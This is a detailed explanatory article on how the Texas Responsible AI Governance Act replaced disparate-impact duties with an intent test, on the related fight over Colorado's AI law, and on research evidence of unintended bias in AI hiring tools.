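# The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and the dispute over intent and disparate impact in AI discrimination law

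## How the Texas bill moved from preventing unequal results to forbidding intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), a state law on the development and use of AI, was signed by Governor Greg Abbott on 22 June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a group protected by civil rights law. The first two versions by its author, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, would have required companies to look for discrimination in their AI systems and guard against it, whether or not anyone intended it. Critics on the right attacked that plan, some of them as regulation in the service of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with a bill based on a long-standing distinction in American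 civil rights law between intentional discrimination and unequal results.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability. An employer commits it by turning down an applicant because she is a woman, or by telling a software vendor to rank women lower. The plaintiff has to prove intent. Courts accept circumstantial evidence, but the evidence has to show that the trait was a reason for the decision.

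Disparate impact means unequal results from a neutral-looking rule. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination, forbade the requirements regardless of the company's motives. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Some other laws, including the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, prohibit only intentional discrimination.

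A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. Suppose a résumé-screening program passes 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. The rejected women must first establish the disparity and trace it to a particular practice, in this case the use of the program. Under Title VII, the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the women can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt. A gap in results alone therefore does not make the program unlawful. But the employer's state of mind plays no part in any of the three steps, and a program can produce such a gap without anyone intending it.

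### The October 2024 draft and HB 1709

The draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* that Capriglione circulated in October 2024 defined "algorithmic discrimination" to cover both unequal treatment and unequal results. The term included any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that a deployed AI system created on the basis of a listed trait. The clause on the draft's purposes was even more explicit, listing protection from the risks of "the intentional or unintentional use" of AI systems.

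The draft followed a model that lawmakers from several states had developed together. *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025), a comparison of the bills by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reports that Capriglione had worked closely with a multistate group led by Connecticut Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, and borrowed many features of Maroney's bill. Colorado had enacted the first law of this kind in 2024.

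On 23 December 2024 Capriglione filed a revised version as House Bill 1709. *H.B. No. 1709* redefined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful discrimination, based on a protected trait, that a deployed system creates "in violation of the laws of this state or federal law". The revision dropped the word "impact" from the definition and "unintentional" from the purposes clause.

On its face, the deletion changed the bill's vocabulary more than its coverage, though a court might have treated it as significant. Both definitions relied on existing law, since the October draft had also covered only treatment or impact that state or federal law already prohibited. Where existing law forbids an unjustified impact, as Title VII does in employment, an AI system that produced one would still have fallen within HB 1709.

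A less conspicuous change, to which systems the bill covered, probably mattered more. Both texts imposed duties only for "high-risk" systems, those with a role in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or medical care. The October draft covered a system if it was a "contributing factor" in the decision. HB 1709 required it to be a "substantial factor", one that was likely to alter the outcome and that weighed more heavily than any other. An employer that used an AI score as one of several roughly equal considerations would have been covered by the October draft but probably not by HB 1709.

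The duties survived largely intact. Capriglione required the developers who make AI systems, the distributors who put them on the market, and the deployers who use them to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Under this ordinary negligence standard, a company could breach its duty without intending harm if it failed to do what a careful company would do about foreseeable risks.

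| Duty | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers, distributors, deployers | Same | None |
| Written report from developer to deployer | Before delivery | Before delivery, with performance measures from a federal framework | None |
| Impact assessment by the deployer | Twice a year, and within 90 days of a major change | Once a year, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
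| Risk management policy | Developers and deployers | Same | None |
| Response to a non-compliant system | Developers and distributors withdraw, disable or recall it as appropriate; deployers suspend use | Same | None |
| Notice to authorities and affected consumers | Within 10 days, for actual or likely discrimination | As soon as practicable, for actual discrimination | None |
| Trained human oversight of decisions | Deployers | None | None |
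| Telling consumers that they are dealing with AI | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Same | Government agencies only |
| Consumer's right to appeal a decision and get an explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer had to write a report explaining how to use the system, what data went into it, and any known limitations that could lead to discrimination. The deployer drew on this report for its impact assessment, which had to describe the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, analyze the foreseeable risks of discrimination, and record the steps taken against them. Deployers had to keep these assessments for at least three years after they last used the system, and the attorney general could demand them. A company that had done all this was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the presumption could be rebutted.

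Small businesses were exempt throughout. For other companies, HB 1709 softened parts of the draft but raised the fine for an ordinary violation left unfixed from $5,000–$10,000 to $50,000–$100,000.

### HB 149 and the intent test

House Bill 149, the later bill despite its lower number, reached the House on 14 March 2025. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149* kept the earlier bill's title but dropped the category of high-risk systems and the duties attached to it: to use reasonable care, send reports to deployers, carry out impact assessments, maintain risk policies and withdraw faulty systems. A two-sentence section replaced them. The first sentence forbade developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", where state or federal law prohibits the discrimination. The second read: "Disparate impact alone is not sufficient to show intent to discriminate."

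The Pluribus News article *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* mistakenly described that second sentence as being about disparate treatment rather than disparate impact. That would have made the sentence nearly meaningless, since intentional discrimination is treating people differently because of a protected trait. The word "alone" meant that the state could use evidence of unequal results in a case but would need something more.

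MultiState described the result as an alternative framework that leaves discriminatory impacts to existing law and requires nobody to check that an AI system is free of them. Dropping the duty to check was the larger part of the change, and would have altered the bill profoundly even if the new section had never mentioned intent. A person can prove intent only after someone has decided to discriminate, whereas the duties in HB 1709 applied before deployment and continued during use.

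HB 149 was broader than its predecessor in one respect. Its discrimination ban covered every AI system, not only those that influenced consequential decisions, and it dropped the small-business exemption. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, wrote in *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) that the refiled bill's key elements were largely limited to government systems. That description fits the rules on disclosure, biometric identification and social scoring, but the discrimination section also applied to private companies.

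### From committee to signature

The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency took testimony on 26 March and approved a substitute on 2 April. According to the committee's *Bill Analysis*, the substitute kept the intent test and added a definition of "protected class", an exemption for insurers and a bar on private lawsuits. It also removed the consumer's right to appeal an AI decision and have it explained, which was the last remaining provision that gave individuals a claim against a company.

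The same document shows that legislators had heard about inadvertent bias, which the intent test leaves out. Its background section reports testimony about unchecked AI systems that "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make erroneous decisions. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) repeated the passage on 20 May. Such statements do not bind a court, and staff often carry them over from one version to the next. Still, the passage fits poorly with a section under which inadvertent bias is not a violation.

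The House approved the bill on second reading on 22 April by 137 to 10 and passed it the next day by 146 to 3. *TX HB149* (2025), a page from the legislative database LegiScan, also lists a vote of 147 to 0 on each of those days. Judging by their place in the bill's history, these appear to be votes on amendments by Capriglione. The certificates at the end of *H.B. No. 149*, the final text the Texas Legislature sent to the governor, confirm the 146 to 3 vote on passage, with one member present and not voting.

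Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, sponsored the bill in the Senate. He presented it in committee as an attempt to create guardrails that allow innovation while protecting people from harm, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). The Committee on Business and Commerce approved its own substitute by 11 to 0. On 23 May the Senate adopted three floor amendments from Schwertner and passed the bill by 31 to 0. None of the late changes altered the test for discrimination. Under the enacted law, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate" intent, a slightly more formal version of the wording Capriglione had filed in March.

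The House concurred in the Senate's amendments on 30 May by 121 to 17, with two members present and not voting. Opposition had grown from three votes to seventeen in five weeks, but the roll calls don't record why. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* quoted a statement calling the legislation the nation's most robust "outcomes-based" framework for AI. For discrimination, at least, that description is hard to defend, because the act does not accept an unequal outcome as sufficient proof.

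Abbott signed the Texas bill on 22 June, while Congress was considering a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with federal money at stake for states that disobeyed. In the Office of the Texas Governor's *Message* (2025), he wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If Congress prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct agencies to ensure that Texas lost no federal funding. He expressed no view in the message on intent or disparate impact. The US Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, nine days after he signed.

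### The ban on political viewpoint discrimination

As filed, HB 149 removed the earlier bill's duties about discrimination by race or sex but added a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination", which Capriglione defined as intentionally limiting what a person can express or hear "based solely on the person's political beliefs, opinions, or affiliation". Online services could not use AI to block, demonetize, "de-boost" or otherwise discriminate against users over their political speech. The earlier bill, HB 1709, included no such ban in its list of prohibited uses, although Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development* reported that it would establish free speech protections for "lawful political discourse".

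Two people who disagreed about the rest of the bill objected to its content moderation provisions. Scott Babwah Brennen, director of the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Pluribus News that it was "surprising and disappointing" to see rules that the Supreme Court had "more or less" rejected. He also thought the rewrite did far less on AI safety than the original. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the rewrite as a "sensible course correction" but said the content moderation provisions still raised concerns.

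Both were thinking of the fight over laws that Texas and Florida passed in 2021 to restrain social media platforms from removing political content. The industry challenged the laws under the First Amendment. Babwah Brennen's "more or less" is about right, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling, but the majority reasoned that a platform's choices about what to show in a feed are protected expression.

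The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency kept the ban but weakened it. According to the committee, its substitute exempted speech that violates a developer's or deployer's publicly available terms of service. Platforms write their own terms, so broad terms could have allowed much of what the ban was meant to stop. The House passed the ban in that form.

The Senate committee removed the provision. Its substitute, printed on 21 May as Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) with Senator Donna Campbell as its author, prohibited AI systems developed or deployed with the "sole intent" of infringing or impairing rights guaranteed under the US Constitution. This is much narrower because a company with any other purpose does not have a sole intent, and because the Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private platform that deletes a post does not ordinarily infringe anyone's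 constitutional rights. On the floor, the Senate added a sentence saying that the clause neither creates nor expands any such right. The discrimination section, by contrast, requires "the intent" to discriminate but does not require it to be the only intent.

### What Capriglione and his colleagues said about the rewrite

In February 2025 Capriglione was still defending HB 1709. He told Pluribus News that there were "valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability" for how AI affects the economy and society, from algorithmic bias to censorship, and that he would keep working with stakeholders. A month later he abandoned the bill's central mechanism and did not immediately answer the outlet's questions about why. Spencer Ward, executive director of the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, wrote in an email that the new bill was "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" from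 the past few months.

Capriglione later gave similar explanations himself. Shortly before the final House vote in April, he described "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and the risks of AI (NY1, 2025). After the signing, he explained the act more fully to IAPP, the news service of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. "We didn't want to be overburdensome," he said, and he listed "listening to industry" among the authors' goals. He said that Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, while Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from its misuse. He indicated that much of the act was aimed at businesses that *knowingly* deploy harmful systems.

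These reasons concern cost and practicality. Judging by his remarks, Capriglione dropped the duties because companies found them too burdensome. He neither rejected disparate impact as a theory of discrimination nor endorsed the charge that HB 1709 was DEI by another name.

There was certainly political pressure, but whether it moved him is a matter of inference. The tech industry and free-market groups had responded to HB 1709 with what TCAI called "aggressive pushback", and Pluribus News observed that the Trump administration's relatively hands-off approach to AI helped their criticism gain acceptance. The rewrite removed what these critics most disliked, and Thierer, one of them, immediately praised it as consistent with the administration's approach. "Stakeholder input" may well refer to this pressure, but Ward's statement does not make clear which stakeholders he meant.

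A second, weaker inference comes from Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, who suggested to IAPP that one goal of scaling back the law was possibly to placate Congress and avoid a complete moratorium. The timing makes this an unlikely explanation for the intent test. Republicans in the US House put the moratorium into their budget bill in May 2025, about two months after Capriglione filed HB 149, and he told IAPP that most of the work was finished before Congress raised the idea. At most, the threat could have influenced the Texas Senate's edits in late May.

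## The case against disparate-impact rules for AI

Opponents of the early Texas bills raised several objections, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others. Many thought the duties were too costly and too broad. Some saw the bills as a way to bring progressive ideology into conservative states. Others argued that companies would treat people differently by race or sex to avoid unequal results. The federal government made this argument in court in 2026 against a similar Colorado law.

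### Cost and breadth

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, attacked the October 2024 draft in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that if a single business used an AI system in a way that had a disparate impact, the system could end up "being taken off the market entirely" until someone fixed the problem.

The draft gives Ball's argument some support. Its definition of discrimination covered "any condition" in which a deployed system created an unlawful impact, and a developer had to withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system as appropriate. One customer's use could therefore have forced a vendor to act on a product that many others were using without trouble. But "as appropriate" allowed a smaller remedy, and the impact had to be unlawful. Ball's claim that a plaintiff would "simply need to show" a disparate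 impact omits the business necessity defense.

Ball's complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because the paperwork duties depended on what a company used AI for and applied even if nothing went wrong. A deployer would have had to write and keep renewing a separate impact assessment for each high-stakes use. He asked whether an electrician who drafts bids with a chatbot would be affecting a consumer's access to services. The small-business exemption, whose limit he put very roughly at $7.5 million in annual revenue, would have spared most electricians, but a mid-sized contractor would have had to answer that question.

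When Capriglione filed HB 1709, Ball wrote in an essay republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that companies could still be liable "regardless of discriminatory intent". That was true only in some fields, because the bill's definition relied on existing law, which varies from field to field. Title VII allows impact claims about jobs, and the Supreme Court has allowed them under the Fair Housing Act and the federal age discrimination law for older workers. The Court has not settled whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them for loans. The 1866 law that guarantees equal rights to make contracts regardless of race requires proof of intent. Under HB 1709, a landlord's screening tool that produced an unjustified racial gap could therefore have counted as algorithmic discrimination, while a law firm's tool for choosing clients that produced the same gap without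 intent probably would not have.

Adam Thierer objected that the bill was redundant. "Discrimination is already flatly illegal under Texas and federal statutes," he wrote on 31 October 2024, in a passage reproduced in R Street Institute's *Consumer group finds flaws in ‘woke’ Texas AI bill*. Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* makes the same point about HB 1709. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, called the bill "a third layer of regulation" in an interview for *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer 2025).

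The two objections conflict, because a bill that only repeated existing law could not also have created a sweeping new liability for unequal results. Its new obligations would have required developers and distributors, who are usually not the employer or landlord that civil rights law holds responsible, to look for discrimination before anyone complained of it. Whether that was worth the money depends largely on how often enforcement of existing law uncovers biased systems without such checks, and Thierer's argument relies on the assumption that it does so often enough.

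Reason Foundation also overstated the bill's breadth. It warned that any AI tool used in hiring, lending or health care could face costly requirements "regardless of its actual influence on decision-making", but HB 1709 applied only when the system was a substantial factor in the decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought this threshold was far too high. He told Meyer that companies could escape the law by having a human "rubber-stamp" the system's recommendations, and that New York City's law on AI in hiring had failed in this way. If he was right, critics overestimated how much the bill would cost companies, and its supporters also overestimated how much it would protect applicants.

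Few cost estimates are available. *Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, put compliance costs at nearly $30 million for a similar Virginia bill, which Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed in March 2025. Its only figures for Texas, a cost of more than $25 million and 20 new state employees, are for the rewritten bill. There is slightly more evidence for the critics' claim that large companies would gain at the expense of small ones. According to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, the human resources software company Workday endorsed the multistate effort behind these bills while facing a discrimination suit over its own hiring tool.

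### Ideology and the Future of Privacy Forum

On 24 January, four days after Donald Trump returned to office, Brian Chau charged in UnHerd (2025) that Texas was about to write DEI into AI law. Chau, a mathematician and software engineer, had recently written a proposal on preemption with Ball. He argued that state bills based on disparate impact could "force AI to subscribe to DEI policies" and bring in a new age of censorship, just as Trump was removing such policies from the federal government.

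Chau's main example was Google's Gemini, which in 2024 generated images of Black Nazis and of Native American women as Founding Fathers. Google suspended the tool's ability to depict people. Chau also wrote that Google had "specifically trained" the model to comply with President Biden's executive order on AI. He gave no source for this claim, and it doesn't fit the order, which was addressed mostly to federal agencies and contained no rule on the racial makeup of generated images. Google said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range made no sense. The discrimination duties in the Texas bills would not have applied to these images anyway, because they concerned decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. The episode does show that a developer trying to avoid one kind of bias can distort a model's output.

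Chau also quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as saying that Texas was about to hand its AI industry to "Biden bureaucrats and Big Tech". In an opinion piece for Fox News (2025), Lonsdale called "algorithmic discrimination" a fuzzy concept that would give regulators broad discretion, and predicted that any new agency would fill up with "leftist bureaucrats and activists". He worried mainly about who would hold power under such laws, and did not mention DEI or racial balancing. Neither he nor Chau used the word "woke", and Ball did not use it in his two essays. The word comes from the press headline on the item that R Street reposted, where it appears in quotation marks.

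Much of the ideological case depended on the origin of the bills. Ball, Chau and Lonsdale all traced them to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington nonprofit that coordinated the multistate group of lawmakers to which Capriglione belonged. In October, Ball wrote that the core of the Texas draft was the work of a "well-funded, sophisticated organization" and listed Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among FPF's members. In January he called FPF progressive, though its membership makes it an unlikely group to run a left-wing campaign against the industry. Chau counted $1.7 million in grants to FPF from three federal agencies under Biden, and Lonsdale put the total at nearly $5 million over three fiscal years. Chau added that FPF had just deleted website statements about promoting equity and advancing Biden's order.

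FPF denied the central claim. In *FPF Clarifies Non-Partisan State Work* (Polonetsky, 2025), its chief executive wrote on 25 February that FPF had played no role in the Texas bill, took no position on it, and had not used the federal grants to fund the working group. He said Capriglione had worked with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, and announced that FPF would stop coordinating the working group. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was not satisfied and wrote to FPF on 7 April asking for information about its grants. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he accused FPF of erasing its past support for Biden's order "in Orwellian fashion".

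The critics were right that the bills had a common source. Capriglione sat on the group's steering committee and, as MultiState reported, borrowed from its chairman's bill. Chau described the group as dominated by Democrats, which was true of the steering committee: it had seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from a California agency. This does not prove that FPF wrote the Texas bill. Ball relied on the resemblance between the bills and the overlap in membership, and he acknowledged that he could find little about who else had taken part. The deletions suggest that FPF wanted to distance itself from Biden's order once Trump had revoked it, but they do not show what the grants paid for.

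The text of the October draft is poor evidence of a DEI program. Its definition protected people of any race or sex, along with religious believers and veterans, so a white man whom an algorithm unlawfully disfavored would have had the same protection as anyone else. A critic can accept this and still object that companies will protect themselves by balancing their results by group.

### Equal protection

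An employer whose résumé screener passes more men than women could narrow the gap by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the job. Lowering the passing score for women would close the gap at once, but it would treat applicants differently because of their sex, and Title VII has explicitly forbidden such separate cutoffs since 1991. Critics fear that a company worried about liability will do the same thing less visibly, for instance by retraining the model until the pass rates match.

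The Supreme Court dealt with this tension in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. It held that an employer may take race into account to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose such a case. The majority did not decide whether disparate-impact law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, though Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would one day have to. In 2015 the Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing, with limits meant to keep defendants from resorting to quotas.

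Defenders of the doctrine can point out that it does not require equal results, only a justification for unequal ones. This is a good legal answer, but cautious companies may still aim for equal results, because matching pass rates are easier to demonstrate than business necessity.

On 23 April 2025 Trump made the critics' argument federal policy with Executive Order 14281. It called for eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, told agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and directed the attorney general to consider whether state laws that impose it are preempted or unconstitutional. A president cannot repeal Title VII by order, so private plaintiffs can still bring impact claims under it. The order did not prompt the Texas rewrite, because Capriglione had filed the intent test almost six weeks earlier. The Texas House passed his bill on the day Trump signed the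 order.

In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, Trump applied the argument to AI, accusing Colorado's 2024 law of forcing AI models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at Jenner & Block. He also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The accusation is fair only if the original result was accurate. A model that correctly predicts job performance becomes less accurate when a company equalizes its scores, but correcting a model that underrates qualified women makes it more accurate.

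### Colorado's law in court

Colorado's law, like the early Texas bills, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful impact. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 but said he had reservations about its effect on innovation, and legislators later postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block it.

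xAI based most of its claims on grounds other than equal protection. It argued that the law was too vague, burdened interstate commerce, and violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reported that the complaint also cited Polis's reservations and similar concerns from five other Colorado Democrats, including Weiser. Citing them was politically useful but added little legal support, because Polis had worried about innovation and competition and had not said that the law discriminated against anyone.

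The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and relied on equal protection alone. Cooper and colleagues divide its argument into two claims, one of which is that the law compels discrimination. The department reasoned that deployers must watch for disparities and correct them before any court has found them unlawful, so "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", in the words of the complaint quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. This claim depends on a prediction about how companies would behave under a law that had never taken effect.

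The Justice Department's other claim, that the law authorizes discrimination, rests on the law's text. Colorado did not count it as algorithmic discrimination to use a system solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". An employer could therefore have used AI to seek out more Black applicants without breaching the state's AI law, but the exception would not have covered a search for more white applicants unless that also increased diversity. The department called this a license to discriminate intentionally. Colorado had a partial answer, since widening a pool of applicants is different from choosing among them, and an exception in a state AI law does not excuse anyone from Title VII. But "customer, or participant pool" is loose wording, and courts are skeptical of racial preferences that aim to remedy historical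 discrimination in general. Even if the department had won completely on this point, Colorado could have deleted the exception and kept the rest of the law, including its disparate-impact rules. The department also presented its intervention as part of a campaign against "woke ideology", so the word "woke" did come from the law's opponents here, unlike in the Texas dispute.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause in enforcement that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had agreed to. The title of *Colorado AI law in flux*, a note by the law firm McDermott, refers to a federal court blocking the law, which wrongly suggests that Chung found against Colorado.

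### The replacement law

Colorado legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the required impact assessments, risk management programs and reports to the attorney general.

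It still requires more than the Texas act does. A company that uses an automated system to "materially influence" a consequential decision must tell the consumer beforehand. If the decision goes against the consumer, the company must explain the system's role and offer a chance to correct wrong data and, in some cases, to have a human reconsider. Developers must still give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and limits. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), developers and deployers can also be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for decisions the system influences. Where those laws allow impact claims, unintended discrimination by an AI system remains illegal. The legislature thus made concessions on the paperwork that Ball and Reason had attacked in the Texas bills, but did not adopt an intent test.

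The change has not ended the complaints about cost. In October the US Chamber of Commerce objected that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the state's only concession on timing was a statement that Weiser would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Intent would guide enforcement there, but it is not part of the legal test. Even after the change, a Trump administration proposal in July singled out the old law, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

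The suit remains open. Under Chung's order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October, and xAI had not filed a motion when the Clearinghouse last updated the docket, on 16 November. The privacy group EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), while McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. The equal protection claims look the most vulnerable because they targeted the duty that Colorado has repealed and an exception to it. The pause in enforcement also covers the replacement law and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion. Cooper and colleagues describe the pause as protecting xAI, but the order's wording does not limit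 it to that company, so Weiser's office may be unable to enforce the new law against anyone when it takes effect in January.

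## The case for covering discrimination nobody intended

Supporters of impact-based rules argue that companies can build discriminatory AI systems without intending to. An employer can train a model on its own past hiring decisions and end up with software that rejects women or Black applicants more often than others. A ban on intentional discrimination does not cover that outcome, and the rejected applicants rarely learn enough about the decision to challenge it.

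### How a model finds a stand-in

Suppose a company received 10,000 applications over ten years, half of them from women, and hired 900 men and 100 women. The women were just as capable, but the managers at the time preferred men. The company now trains a model to pick new applicants who resemble its past hires. Its engineers delete the field that records each applicant's sex so that the model cannot use it.

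The résumés still contain other clues to sex. Suppose 500 of the women attended all-women colleges, and managers hired them at the same 2% rate as other women. In the training data, 10 of those 500 applicants got a job, compared with 990 of the remaining 9,500, or about 10%. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors in predicting who got hired, and marking down applicants from all-women colleges reduces those errors, so the college becomes a stand-in for sex. Engineers can delete college names too, but sports, career breaks and word choice also tend to differ between men and women, and a model can combine several weak clues into a strong one.

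Amazon had this problem with a recruiting tool, now retired, that it trained on a decade of its own hiring data. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, the tool favored men and counted references to all-women colleges against applicants.

The model in the example predicts the old managers' decisions well but job performance poorly. Other stand-ins for sex are relevant to the job. More men than women hold forklift licenses, for example, and an employer hiring forklift drivers has good reason to ask for one. Under the business necessity defense, the employer could keep the license requirement but would struggle to justify a penalty for attending a women's college.

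### Four million job applications

The largest body of evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company provided the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

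The games measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". The games do not directly record race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The results are therefore a fair test of what can happen when a company tries not to discriminate.

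Bommasani and colleagues used the "four-fifths rule" from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule of thumb, a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar analysis of the totals and found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

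The federal guidelines, however, apply to each job separately. A model that recommends too few Black applicants for one position and plenty for another can look fair once someone adds the two together. When the researchers examined the positions one by one, they found the following:

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions examined | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
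|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 10.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 0.5% |

These shares are corrected for the number of positions tested. Without that correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. The affected positions drew about 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the software had recommended both groups for those jobs at the rate of the most successful group, it would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates.

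Because several employers may buy from the same vendor, an applicant can also face much the same judgment repeatedly. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended 4% for none of them, more than chance would predict. Some models served more than one employer, so a rejection at one company guaranteed a rejection at another. This gives some support for placing duties on developers, as the early Texas bills did, because an individual employer sees only its own applicants. But many of the people rejected everywhere may have no protected trait in common, and neither a ban on intentional discrimination nor a disparate impact rule would help them.

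The study does not show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure whether the games predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, and a court would want to know both. They also did not see employers' final decisions. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, and many applied from outside the United States. Résumé screeners may also behave differently from games. Human recruiters can also discriminate. The study cites an earlier experiment with fictitious résumés that found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, though that percentage does not measure the same thing as the study's own.

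### Language models that favor different groups

Employers can now also use general-purpose language models to read résumés, and the direction of bias varies from one model to another. In *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* (2025), Jason Solomon and Abby Frerick of the National Institute for Workers' Rights, an advocacy group, cite research in which AI systems selected résumés with white-associated names 85% of the time. The number matches a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, but in that study 85% was the share of tests in which white-associated names did significantly better, not the share of résumés selected. Female-associated names were favored in only 11% of the tests.

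*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern when five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the candidates' apparent race and sex assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. The study estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

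Critics of the early Texas bills can cite the higher scores for women as a sign that developers overcorrect. Supporters can answer that a man whom a model scores lower because of his sex is no more likely than a woman to find someone who intended it. Both sides have reason to want employers to test the system they use, because nobody can tell from AI's general reputation which group a particular system will disadvantage.

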